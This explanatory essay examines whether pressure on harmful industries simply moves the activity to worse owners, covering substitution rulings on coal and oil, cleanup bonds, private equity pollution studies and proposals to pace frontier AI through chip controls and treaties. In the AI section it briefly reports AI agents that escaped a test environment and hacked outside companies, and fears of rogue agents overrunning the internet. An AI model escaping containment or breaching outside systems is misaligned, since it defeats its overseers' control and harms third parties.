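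Those side effects can change the replacement rate. Suppose four other chemists could do George's job and the laboratory asks each in turn. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the laboratory fills the post 94% of the time. If stigma raises the chance of refusal to 90%, it fills the post only 34% of the time. So whether "someone else would do it" is true depends partly on how many other people feel the stigma. The laboratory could respond by offering more money or recruiting abroad, and the stigma would then have to deter the candidates this attracts too.

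### Coal and oil in court

Mining companies and governments have also argued in court that if one mine or well does not open, another will supply the same fuel. Lawyers call this the market substitution argument. Judges have often rejected it, though usually on narrower grounds than campaigners would like.

The fullest treatment is a US appeals court opinion by Judge Mary Briscoe. In 2010 the Bureau of Land Management published an environmental study of its plans to lease more federal land around two Wyoming mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or about 6% of US emissions in 2008, but the bureau concluded that refusing the leases would not lower national emissions because other mines would replace the coal.

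In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (Briscoe, 2017), the court found this assumption of perfect substitution "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for overturning an agency's decision. The bureau had no data to support the assumption, which was also irrational because it contradicted basic supply and demand. The bureau itself said that replacement coal would cost more. In a government forecast the bureau relied on, US coal use was 16% lower in 2030 if delivered coal cost 52% more.

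Even if other mines had replaced 90% of the coal, emissions would have fallen by about 38 million tons a year. The bureau also said that the replacement coal would do more environmental damage. At 90% replacement, that coal would have to be about 11% more harmful per ton to cancel the gain.

The court did not estimate how much of the coal other mines would replace or require the bureau to use an economic model. It ordered the bureau to revise its analysis but did not cancel the leases, and companies were already mining three of them. Briscoe noted that an agency may choose the more harmful option if it discloses rational reasons. The bureau argued that it would have issued the leases even if it had found a significant difference in emissions, but the judges declined to consider that argument because the bureau had not raised it in the lower court.

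The Australian case concerned Rocky Hill, a proposed mine in New South Wales that would supply coal for steelmaking. The company's expert made the full replacement argument, claiming that other mines would take Rocky Hill's place and would be worse. He said that Australian mines met some of the world's highest environmental standards, that Australian coal was relatively clean, and that if Australia did not meet the demand, investment would flow to new mines in countries such as India and Indonesia.

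The judge, Brian Preston, refused permission in February 2019. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019), he reviewed the expert evidence and dismissed the substitution defense as speculative, adding that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine elsewhere might cause the same one. The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) put the mine's total emissions at 37.8 million tonnes or more, nearly all from burning the coal, and Preston held that it did not matter if this was a small fraction of the global total. His reasoning resembles Glover's reply to the bandits.

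Preston refused the mine partly on climate grounds, but Clayton Utz's *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions* (2019), a law firm's note, describes the main grounds as social and economic. The case therefore does not show that substitution would have decided the outcome. He also did not rule that every new coal mine must be refused. Walker (2019) points out in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* that this was an appeal on the merits, in which the judge decides for himself whether to approve the project, and that the court has seldom had that power over a new coal mine. The ruling still had influence. *Gloucester Resources case* reports that the state's planning commission used similar climate reasoning to reject the large Bylong coal project in September 2019.

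The British case was about procedure. In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that Surrey County Council had acted unlawfully in approving an oil project. Leigh Day's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council & others*, a memo by the claimant's solicitors, explains that the approval was unlawful because the environmental assessment omitted the emissions from burning the oil and the council's reasons for omitting them were flawed.

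In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council*, Lord Leggatt wrote for the majority that leaving oil in the ground in one place does not lead to an equal increase in production elsewhere. He cited a UN estimate which implies that other producers replace 0.4 to 0.8 of each barrel left in the ground. But the dispute was over what the environmental assessment had to include, and the court did not rule on how much oil others would produce. The council could still approve the project after a proper assessment. According to New Law Journal, Lord Leggatt also limited the duty to likely effects that can be meaningfully assessed. Lord Sales, dissenting, warned against an "artificially wide interpretation" of the rules.

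Three months later the High Court in London addressed substitution more directly when it quashed the permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven, in Cumbria. The developer had claimed that the mine's coal would displace American coal and add nothing to global emissions. The judge held that the government could not lawfully assume this.

The Wyoming ruling is now a less reliable precedent for campaigners, because the US Supreme Court has since given agencies more room to defend the limits of what they study. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the court held that an agency approving a railway to carry oil out of Utah did not have to study the effects of the drilling and refining at either end, and it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on such reviews. The decision was not based on perfect substitution, however, and courts may still reject an assumption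 with no evidence behind it.

### What refusal does for the victims

The most serious objection to this is that a duty not to take part protects the conscience of the person who refuses but may do nothing for the victims. George's refusal doesn't help the people exposed to the zealous chemist's weapons. If it speeds up the research, they are worse off, and they could reasonably ask why his integrity should count for more than their lives.

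Defenders of refusal can say that George knows what he would do in the laboratory but has only a colleague's word for what the other man would do. People who predict a worse replacement also often profit from staying, as oil and tobacco executives do. Their self-interest is a good reason to demand evidence before accepting the prediction as an excuse. It is a weaker reason to refuse once evidence supports the prediction, and it does not apply when an independent observer predicts the same thing.

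Williams's argument is also limited to individuals who refuse a particular job. A campaign tries to change what thousands of people and companies do, for the sake of those the industry harms, so campaigners cannot appeal to George's integrity if the harm grows. An engineer may be right to turn down a job at an AI company even though a less careful person will take it, but a campaign to make every careful engineer turn it down is justified only if it leaves the public safer.

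## The view that rules must follow the industry wherever it goes

A third group accepts that stigmatized industries move, but blames this on pressure that reaches only some companies. A campaign that can embarrass Shell but not a private oil company gives Shell a reason to sell assets and the private company a chance to buy them cheaply. This group proposes attaching obligations to something the activity requires, such as the oil well, the cigarette pack or the computer chip, so that whoever takes over the activity also takes on the obligations, whether or not disapproval bothers them.

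In the formula for net harm, a rule that travels with an asset or product lowers relative harm. Suppose an activity causes 100 units of harm, and a buyer takes over all of it and does 1.6 times as much harm per unit. Total harm rises by 60 units. If a rule holds the buyer to the seller's standards, total harm stays the same, and if the rule makes the buyer 20% cleaner than the seller was, total harm falls by 20 units. Controlling an essential input lowers the replacement rate instead. At a relative harm of 1.6, cutting the replacement rate from 0.7 to 0.2 changes the result from a rise of 12 units to a fall of 68.

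### Sale contracts and emissions reports

An oil company that emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year can sell a field that emits 2 million and report a 20% cut, even if the field's emissions don't change under its new owner. *Transferred Emissions Are Still Emissions*, from Columbia University's Sabin Center, attributes this to reporting rules that let companies combine such cuts with those from better equipment or closures. It recommends reporting emissions by asset and jurisdiction, so that the field's 2 million tonnes stay visible after the sale. This would stop the seller from taking credit for a cut it didn't make, but it would not require the buyer to run the field any better.

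A sale contract can bind the new owner to rules. The Environmental Defense Fund suggests that sellers require buyers to follow set practices on methane leaks, flaring (burning off unwanted gas) and the eventual dismantling of the site. Banks that finance the deal could insist on the same terms, and investors could ask how much of a company's annual emissions cut came from selling assets.

A buyer who must fix leaks will offer less for the field. A seller who wants the full price can leave such conditions out, so voluntary conditions have the same gap as the campaign that prompted the sale. The conditions also need to bind later owners, because a promise that lapses at the next sale may end well before the field does. In four large oil and gas states, a typical well changes hands every 13 years, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental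 risks* (2026).

### What a cleanup bond does

An operator should plug a well at the end of its life, because an open well can leak gas, contaminate groundwater or explode. The Ford School of Public Policy reports that plugging a typical well costs $22,000 to $180,000, and that the financial guarantees states demand are often too low to make companies do it. A cleanup bond is one such guarantee. The operator deposits money or pays an insurer to guarantee the amount, and the state takes the money if the operator leaves the well open.

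An oil well might have $60,000 of profit left in it and cost $100,000 to plug. To a large company that has to pay for the plugging, the well is worth minus $40,000. A small company with no other assets can collect the $60,000, go bankrupt and leave the well to the state, so to it the well is worth $60,000. If the large company pays the small one $20,000 to take the well, the large company is $20,000 better off and the small one makes $80,000. Their combined gain of $100,000 equals the plugging cost, which they have passed to the public.

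The table shows how a bond changes this, leaving aside interest and insurers' fees.

| Bond | Value of the well to a buyer who plans to abandon it | Combined gain from the sale | Bill left to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| $100,000 | −$40,000 | None | None |

With a full bond, the two companies gain nothing from the buyer's bankruptcy. The sale goes ahead only if the buyer can run the well more cheaply or get more out of it. If the buyer fails anyway, the state has the money to plug the well. The bond has to match the cost of plugging each well, since a flat $22,000 bond would cover the cheapest and leave $158,000 unpaid on the most expensive.

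When buyers expect to pay for the cleanup, the owner may be unable to sell the site and close it instead, as BHP chose to do at Mount Arthur. Bonds that cover the full cleanup cost would probably make such closures more common.

Full bonds would also shut out careful operators who cannot raise $100,000 per well in advance. A state that suddenly demanded them on old wells might bankrupt the present owners before they had plugged any. And because the bonds cover only cleanup, they do nothing about the carbon dioxide released when customers burn the oil.

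### A common minimum for cigarettes

A rule about a product applies to every company that sells it in a country. If the law requires a health warning on every cigarette pack, a smoker who switches from Philip Morris to a local brand sees the same warning. But the law applies only in that country, and a company barred from advertising there can spend the money in another. A government may also hesitate to act alone if it expects smuggled cigarettes or foreign advertising to undo its efforts.

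Governments can agree on a shared minimum by treaty. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, commits its members to measures such as pack warnings and limits on advertising, and encourages them to go further. A minimum works better than a uniform rule, which would hold strict countries to whatever the most reluctant would accept. To make moving less rewarding for a company, a minimum only has to narrow the differences between countries' rules, not eliminate them. But it works only where governments join the treaty and enforce it, which they have done unevenly for tobacco.

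### Chips and the developer who does not care

A government that refuses to sign a treaty may still need a product that the treaty's members control. This gives the members power over that government if the product has no good substitute, few firms make it, and those firms' governments agree on whom to refuse. Coal doesn't give them this power because many countries mine it.

*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, explains that NVIDIA designs most of the chips that train frontier AI and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds. Even developers who think AI risk is nonsense depend on these three companies, so the governments that oversee the companies can slow those developers without persuading them. US export controls on chips already use this bottleneck, although they cannot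 recall chips that a developer has already bought.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later, on July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

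They went to the government because no company wants to slow down first. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that a company that holds back for even a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. It also notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

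The signatories asked for the means to slow down, though governments might never use them. Their request places no duty on countries that stay out and leaves open what to do about those countries.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a more capable version of OpenAI's rogue agents could do catastrophic damage. He did not propose to stop training. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that another year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

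Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

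Without that last step, the plan would restrain only developers in democracies, which is the partial pressure that supporters of this view warn about. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to hold China back by other means. He supports restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against model theft and unauthorized distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs). He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. Talks could begin with a ban on AI help for biological weapons and work up to an agreed "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

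A country outside the agreement would therefore have trouble getting chips, but China might gain little by joining. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wants the United States to hold "the line on export controls" while it seeks China's cooperation. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, cites a model of a two-player race in which the side that is behind stops sprinting if its fear of a catastrophe grows, but not if it is short of chips. The columnist counts three paragraphs on chips in the first essay and one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about incidents. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to exclude China from AI governance.

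### A draft treaty that reaches non-members

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the third view most fully in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

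Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10²⁴ calculations and monitors training above 10²². The ban would start at less than a tenth of the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. Members would have to move any chip cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors can monitor.

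They would also restrict research into more efficient training, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Each year, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection, and inspectors would need to check home computers.

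Under the draft, countries that stay out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI explains that members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it. Countries that join could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which gives them more reason to sign than chip controls alone would.

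### What could go wrong with rules for everyone

Universal rules may arrive after the danger they are meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and with every year of delay more chips spread and each chip becomes more useful for training. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei feared that a swarm of rogue agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, far less time than most treaties take.

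If everyone waits for a universal rule, the industry carries on unrestrained. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want the United States to pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan uses partial restraint to seek a universal rule, but it gives up some of the American lead for a deal that may fail.

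Governments may also agree only to a weak rule. In his sequel Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if kept up throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain, but both delays are far shorter than the years Lifland thinks safety work needs.

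Negotiators also tend to set limits on things they can check. The columnist in The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them, and that later arms treaties capped missiles that satellites could count. Nobody outside a data center can tell whether an AI system inside is training its own successor or answering ordinary questions. Chips can be counted, which is a good reason to build a treaty around them for as long as training needs them in large numbers.

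A rule strong enough to bind everyone gives great power to whoever writes and enforces it. Under the draft agreement, that would initially be the United States and China, acting by consensus. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but argue that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument depends on their belief that somebody will soon be able to build and control such a system. The Toda Peace Institute wants a United Nations process in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks help set the standards.

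Companies could gain power too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. Rules that require expensive certificates could protect the companies already ahead. Amodei compares his evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank examiners work for the regulator, while AI companies would invite and contract these evaluators themselves.

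The demand for universal rules can also become an excuse. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser who accused Anthropic of racing ahead, says the leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down, according to The New Indian Express. A company can safely endorse a rule it expects governments will never pass. What it does in the meantime is better evidence of what it wants, and so far Anthropic has offered a two-week wait and access for evaluators.

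## Who bought the oil wells and polluting plants, and what happened next

An oil well or a factory usually keeps running after a sale, so the replacement rate is close to 1 and the net effect of the sale depends mainly on relative harm. Regulators or satellites record much of what these sites release, so researchers can check whether buyers are more careless than sellers.

### Where the oil and gas fields went

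The Environmental Defense Fund analyzed 2,995 oil and gas deals around the world between 2017 and 2021. In 886 of them, a publicly traded company sold to a private one, and in 541 a private company sold to a publicly traded one. The analysis also covered four climate commitments: a net-zero target, a methane target, a promise to end routine flaring, and membership of a partnership for measuring methane. Deals in which the seller had made a commitment that the buyer lacked rose from about 10% of the total in 2018 to 15% in 2021. By value, they rose from 15% to 30%.

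The labels behind these percentages date from early 2022. A company that sold a field in 2017 and first promised net zero in 2021 therefore counts as a committed seller, although it had made no such promise when it sold. This probably overstates how often companies broke the spirit of a pledge by selling. It cannot by itself explain the rise, because each company has the same label in every year.

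In most deals, neither the buyer nor the seller had made any of these commitments, so the typical sale did not move a field to an owner with weaker pledges. Many sellers also had ordinary business reasons to sell. Occidental Petroleum, for example, sold $9.2 billion of assets in 2021 to help pay off debt. Because a pledge is only a rough guide to how a company runs its wells, the Environmental Defense Fund also looked at three sales in detail.

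### Two sales in Texas and one in Nigeria

The three cases came from deals that already looked risky and had good data, and the Environmental Defense Fund says they do not represent oil and gas deals in general. They can show that harm sometimes rises after a sale, but not how often.

In July 2021 the oil company Apache sold about 2,100 wells in West Texas to Slant Operating, a small firm backed by private equity. About 40% of the wells were inactive. At its past pace, Slant would need more than 120 years to plug them. Apache was plugging 169 wells a year in the region, and at that rate it could plug its own remaining 1,500 in about nine years. But the median inactive well in Slant's portfolio had been idle for more than 25 years, so earlier owners had evidently left many of these wells unplugged for a long time too.

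The evidence in the second Texas case is weaker than its heading's claim that the sale led to "significantly higher flaring". Oasis Petroleum sold its Delaware Basin wells to another small firm, Percussion, in March 2021. Oasis already had a flaring rate of 11.7%, compared with 1.5% for the basin. In the six months after the sale, the basin's rate fell to 0.93%, while flaring at the sold wells stayed about the same. Percussion didn't reduce flaring as other operators did, but Oasis might not have done so either.

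Harm rose more clearly at Umuechem, an oil field in the Niger Delta that Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold to a Nigerian company, Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, in January 2021. Satellites detected almost no routine flaring there between 2013 and the sale. Afterwards the field flared about 4.1 million cubic feet of gas a week, which would release roughly 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if it all burned. The Environmental Defense Fund gives no output figures for the field, and the buyer wanted to triple production, so higher output may explain some of the flaring. It is unlikely to explain all of it unless the field had hardly been producing before.

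Much larger Nigerian sales followed. Eni sold its onshore business to the Nigerian company Oando in 2024, and in March 2025 Shell completed the sale of its onshore subsidiary to Renaissance, a consortium of mostly Nigerian companies. One field is a poor guide to how these buyers will behave. A fair test would compare spills, flaring and output over several years before and after each sale, and would account for pipeline theft, which causes spills and cuts output whoever owns the field. The new owners have had the fields for little more than two years at most, which is too short for that comparison.

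Extra flaring adds less to the climate damage from a barrel of oil than these cases might suggest, because most of the carbon dioxide comes from customers burning the fuel. Suppose a barrel causes 100 units of climate harm, 85 from burning it and 15 from producing it. A buyer who doubles the emissions from production causes 115 units, so relative harm is 1.15. For people who live beside the flare and breathe its smoke, relative harm may be much closer to 2.

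The Sabin Center studied fields sold by seven of the largest Western oil companies and found that emissions intensity was higher, on average, after the sale. Careless buyers could explain the increase, but oil fields also usually need more energy per barrel as they age, so some of it might have happened under the old owners. Only a comparison with similar unsold fields can separate the effect of new ownership from that of aging.

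### Factories that polluted as much as before

Duchin and colleagues made that kind of comparison for American factories. They studied 888 deals between 2000 and 2020, involving 1,105 plants that must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Most were in heavily polluting industries such as chemicals and metal products.

For each chemical at each plant, they compared the change after a sale with the change at unsold plants over the same period. If releases of a solvent fell by 5% at both a sold plant and similar unsold plants, they would not attribute the fall to the sale. They found no difference between sold and unsold plants in total releases or in releases relative to production. Weighting the chemicals by toxicity did not change the result. The new owners also recycled and treated about as much waste as the old ones.

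Duchin and colleagues found no fall in pollution at the seller's or buyer's other plants, as there might have been if the seller had spent the money on cleaning up its plants or the buyer had cut back elsewhere. Sold plants also stayed open about as long as unsold ones. For these factories, then, both the replacement rate and relative harm were close to 1.

The study may have missed small changes. Its tests could detect effects as small as about 2% to 3% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely releases vary. The average release of a chemical was 16,893 pounds a year, but the median was 483, because a few plants release very large amounts. A change too small to detect across the whole sample could therefore matter at an ordinary plant. The plants also report their own releases, so an increase would not show up in the data if new owners reported less carefully.

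The plants tended to go to companies under less pressure. Compared with sellers, buyers were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private and 5.1 points less likely to have an ESG rating, which scores a company on environmental, social and governance matters. They were also about 6 points more likely to be headquartered in a Republican-voting county. These gaps are moderate, so many plants must have passed between fairly similar companies.

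Even so, the result doesn't fit well with the expectation that less scrutiny means more pollution. EPA rules may have held buyers and sellers to about the same standard. Or public pressure may have given the sellers a reason to sell without ever making them run the plants more cleanly, in which case the buyers had no extra precautions to drop.

The sellers gained from the deals in other ways. Their ESG ratings rose by about 22% of a standard deviation, and they became 12 percentage points more likely to mention environmental improvements when talking to investors. Many sold to a supplier, a customer or a joint venture partner. Qiping Xu, one of the three researchers, explains in *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025) that a company can sell to a "friend" and keep buying what the plant makes.

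Xu's results suggest that the less visible companies are buying dirty plants but running them no worse than the previous owners did. This is narrower than her description of a market split between firms that appear to be getting greener and "a sector that keeps getting dirtier".

### Idle wells that stay open

Factories keep operating for years, but many oil wells change owners when they have little left to produce and will soon need to be cleaned up at the owner's expense. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examines what happens to these wells. It follows hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Those states produce about 45% of American oil and gas.

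Five years after a transfer, an idle well was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than an idle well that had stayed with its owner. That means about 50 more unplugged wells for every 1,000 idle wells sold. Plugging those 50 would cost between $1 million and $9 million, at $20,000 to $180,000 a well. Some owners will plug their wells later, but an unplugged well can do damage in the meantime.

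The size of the new owner made a large difference. The approximate figures in the table are relative to an idle well that a large firm kept.

| What happened to the idle well | Change in the chance of plugging within five years |
|---|---|
| A medium-sized firm kept it | −3 points |
| A small firm kept it | −4 points |
| A large firm transferred it to a small one | −9 points |
| A medium-sized firm transferred it to a small one | −9 points |
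| A small firm transferred it to another small one | −13 points |

Small firms plug fewer idle wells even without a sale, but that accounts for less than half of the gap in plugging after a large firm transfers a well. The rest could come from which wells owners choose to sell. Low-earning wells change hands more often, and some buyers may leave a well open because they hope to restart it.

Transferred wells produced about as much as other wells overall. Those that went to small firms produced less but were more likely to remain in production, as one would expect if small firms have lower costs and can profit from wells that a large company would shut. Such sales can make business sense without anyone avoiding paying what they owe. They may still be bad for the climate, because they keep oil flowing that might otherwise have stayed underground.

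### Who can walk away from the bill

Armitage and colleagues argue that companies can avoid environmental liabilities by selling old wells to owners too poor to pay for plugging them. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court cannot collect money that an owner doesn't have.

Duchin and colleagues looked for the same pattern among factory buyers, but found that the plants did not generally go to struggling firms that could use bankruptcy to escape environmental claims. On average, the buyers were less likely to default on their debts than the sellers.

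Both findings can be right, because abandoning a site pays only when the cleanup would cost more than the profit still to come. Suppose a factory will earn $50 million over the rest of its life and cost $10 million to clean up. An owner who abandons it gives up a net $40 million. The old oil well in the earlier example would have cost more to plug than it had left to earn, so abandoning it paid. A weak buyer therefore has little advantage with a working factory but a large one with a nearly depleted well, unless a full cleanup bond removes that advantage.

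The comparison of default risk also has limits. An average can hide a few very weak buyers, and even a few abandoned sites can be expensive for the public. Estimates of default risk also usually depend on share prices or published accounts, which many private companies don't have, so the least transparent buyers may be the hardest to include.

Factories could come to resemble oil wells as they age, because in a plant's last few years the remaining profit may no longer cover the cost of cleaning up. Duchin and colleagues found that sold plants survived about as long as unsold ones, so most of the sold plants probably still had enough value to be worth looking after. Their result is weaker evidence about plants in those last few years.

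### Private equity and fracking

Some of the best evidence contradicts critics' expectation that private equity firms are especially careless owners. Critics expect this because the firms' managers borrow heavily, aim to sell within a few years and earn a share of the profit, so they seem to have a strong incentive to save money on pollution control.

*Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* (Bellon, 2021) used data on 139,809 American wells fracked between 2010 and 2019. Fracking forces water and chemicals into rock to release oil and gas. The paper examined 110 private equity acquisitions by comparing wells drilled in the same small area in the same year, where the rock and the distance to a pipeline were similar. On average, private equity ownership cut the use of toxic chemicals by 70% and flaring by 50%. Bellon bases his claim that satellite measures of carbon dioxide fell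 by half on the drop in flaring.

Bellon thinks the new owners used fewer toxic chemicals and flared less gas for financial reasons. A company that uses toxic chemicals may have to pay if they contaminate the area, or face stricter rules later. Flaring saves the cost of connecting a well to a pipeline, but it wastes gas that the company could sell for years. An owner who watches the managers closely is more likely to notice the lost income.

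If that is the reason, private equity firms should pollute more when they expect to get away with it. Bellon tested this using changes in the risk of regulation on federal and Native American land. In 2015 the Bureau of Land Management issued rules to restrict fracking there. A court blocked them before they took effect, and the Trump administration withdrew them in 2017. California and environmental groups challenged the withdrawal in January 2018, which made regulation more likely again.

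While regulation looked unlikely, companies owned by private equity used more toxic chemicals on this land than at their wells elsewhere. The increase slightly more than cancelled the average benefit of private equity ownership there. Bellon estimates that the change in the legal outlook raised pollution in the affected areas by about 30% between 2016 and 2018.

His revised draft, Bellon (2022), focuses on this link with regulation. About 27% of all the wells in its larger sample used at least one toxic chemical. In states with stricter enforcement, private equity ownership lowered the chance of a well using one by about 25 percentage points, relative to its effect in other states. Where the fracking rules had collapsed, private equity ownership raised the chance by about 40 points. When private equity firms paid for wells but had no control over the company, enforcement made no clear difference,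 which suggests that the new owners made the decisions.

These later estimates compare a company's wells in one place with its wells in another, so they show that private equity responds strongly to the risk of liability, but not whether a company became cleaner overall after the buyout. The averages of 70% and 50% come from the 2021 draft and do not appear in the abstract of *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, the version in the *Review of Financial Studies*, so they warrant more caution than the finding that liability matters.

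According to the published abstract, the results also apply only to buyouts in which one private owner sold to another. A small private driller may have lacked the money or expertise to reduce pollution, which a private equity fund could supply, but Shell and ExxonMobil already have both. The study therefore cannot show that a field becomes cleaner when an oil major sells it to a fund.

### Private equity and power stations

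In *Private Equity and Gas Emissions*, Bai and Wu (2026) matched 102 American fossil-fuel power stations that private equity firms bought with 102 similar stations that those firms did not buy, using characteristics such as state, main fuel, size, age and efficiency. After the buyouts, the acquired stations' carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity fell by 4.2% relative to the matched stations.

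Bai and Wu could also tell where the improvement came from, because a station's emissions depend on two things:

emissions per unit of electricity = emissions per unit of fuel energy × fuel energy per unit of electricity

The second term, which measures how much fuel the station wastes, fell by 4.0%. The first term therefore fell by only about 0.2% (0.998 × 0.960 ≈ 0.958), which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The new owners cut emissions mainly by wasting less fuel, which also helped lower fuel costs by 7.3% for each unit of electricity. Their spending on pollution control did not change significantly.

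Private equity firms that claimed to care about ESG cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity about three times as much as other private equity owners, which cut them by 2.7%. They also cut nitrogen oxide emissions per unit of fuel energy by 16.6%, which requires better pollution control, not just more efficient use of fuel. A buyer's attitude can therefore affect relative harm even when the law stays the same.

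The improvement was larger at stations that came from a corporation selling off part of its business, which bears directly on displacement. A more efficient station could emit more in total if it ran for longer, but the study found no significant change in how long the stations ran or how much electricity they generated. Lower costs might still keep an old station open for more years, which would offset some of the gain.

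Bai and Wu also summarize a 2020 study by Shive and Forster, which found that independent private companies were less likely to pollute than public companies or companies owned by private equity. It found no significant difference between the last two. A sale by a public company to a private one therefore does not necessarily lead to more pollution, although the Environmental Defense Fund classified every such sale as risky.

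Evidence from poorer countries is much thinner. Americans for Financial Reform's *Private Equity’s Fossil Fuel Footprint Deepens Climate Injustice in the Global South* reports that 13 private equity firms owned 123 fossil fuel assets there in June 2025, and that 57 of these had shown economic, social or environmental risks under their ownership. But a count of such assets cannot show whether other owners would have run them better.

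### Relative harm depends on who pays

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different kinds of harm. The table turns their main results into relative harm.

| Study | Harm measured | Relative harm after the change of owner | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and Wu | Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity | About 0.96 | The owner pays for wasted fuel |
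| Bellon | Toxic chemicals in fracking | About 0.3 on average, but slightly above 1 where regulation became unlikely | The owner, if regulators or courts can make it pay |
| Duchin and colleagues | Toxic releases from factories | About 1 | Partly the owner, through EPA penalties |
| Armitage and colleagues | Idle wells left open | Above 1 | The public, if the owner cannot pay |

Owners have a financial reason to prevent harm only if they can't pass its cost to someone else. Wasted fuel costs them money even without an environmental law. Their incentive to prevent toxic chemical releases depends on whether they expect regulators or courts to act. For an old well, the incentive also depends on whether the owner will still have money when cleanup is due, and even a strict law can fail if the company is bankrupt by then.

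One sale can therefore reduce some harms and increase others. The buyer of an old oil field might use less fuel in its pumps but flare more gas and leave more wells unplugged. A climate campaigner and a farmer whose water comes from under the field could reasonably disagree about whether that sale did more harm than good.

The law can also change after the sale. On federal and Native American land, private equity firms began to use more toxic chemicals once new rules looked unlikely, even though the kind of owner had not changed. A buyer may behave well in its first year because it expects strict enforcement. If the government then relaxes enforcement, the same buyer can become a worse owner than the company it replaced.

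## Whether state oil companies grew because the majors withdrew

When an oil major sells its fields or stops looking for new ones, a national oil company may take its place, and that company's government may not care what Western investors think. S&P Global (2021) called the majors' loss of market share to state companies an "inevitable outcome" of their pullback. A CSIS commentary from the same year, *Pathways for National Oil Companies in the Energy Transition*, was more cautious. It expected some state companies to grow as the majors shrank, but warned against assuming that state companies in general were on the rise or could fill the gap.

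### How much state companies produce

National oil companies (NOCs) produced about half of the world's oil and gas in 2024 and control close to 60% of reserves, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Advancing Methane Emissions Reductions by National Oil Companies*. Saudi Aramco and the National Iranian Oil Company together produce roughly as much as all seven majors. *Santa Marta*, from the nonprofit Natural Resource Governance Institute (NRGI), puts the NOC share of production at 54% for oil and 50% for gas in 2025, with a projected rise to about 62% by 2050. The majors account for less than 13% of output and reserves, according to the IEA's *The Oil and Gas Industry in Net Zero Transitions* (2023).

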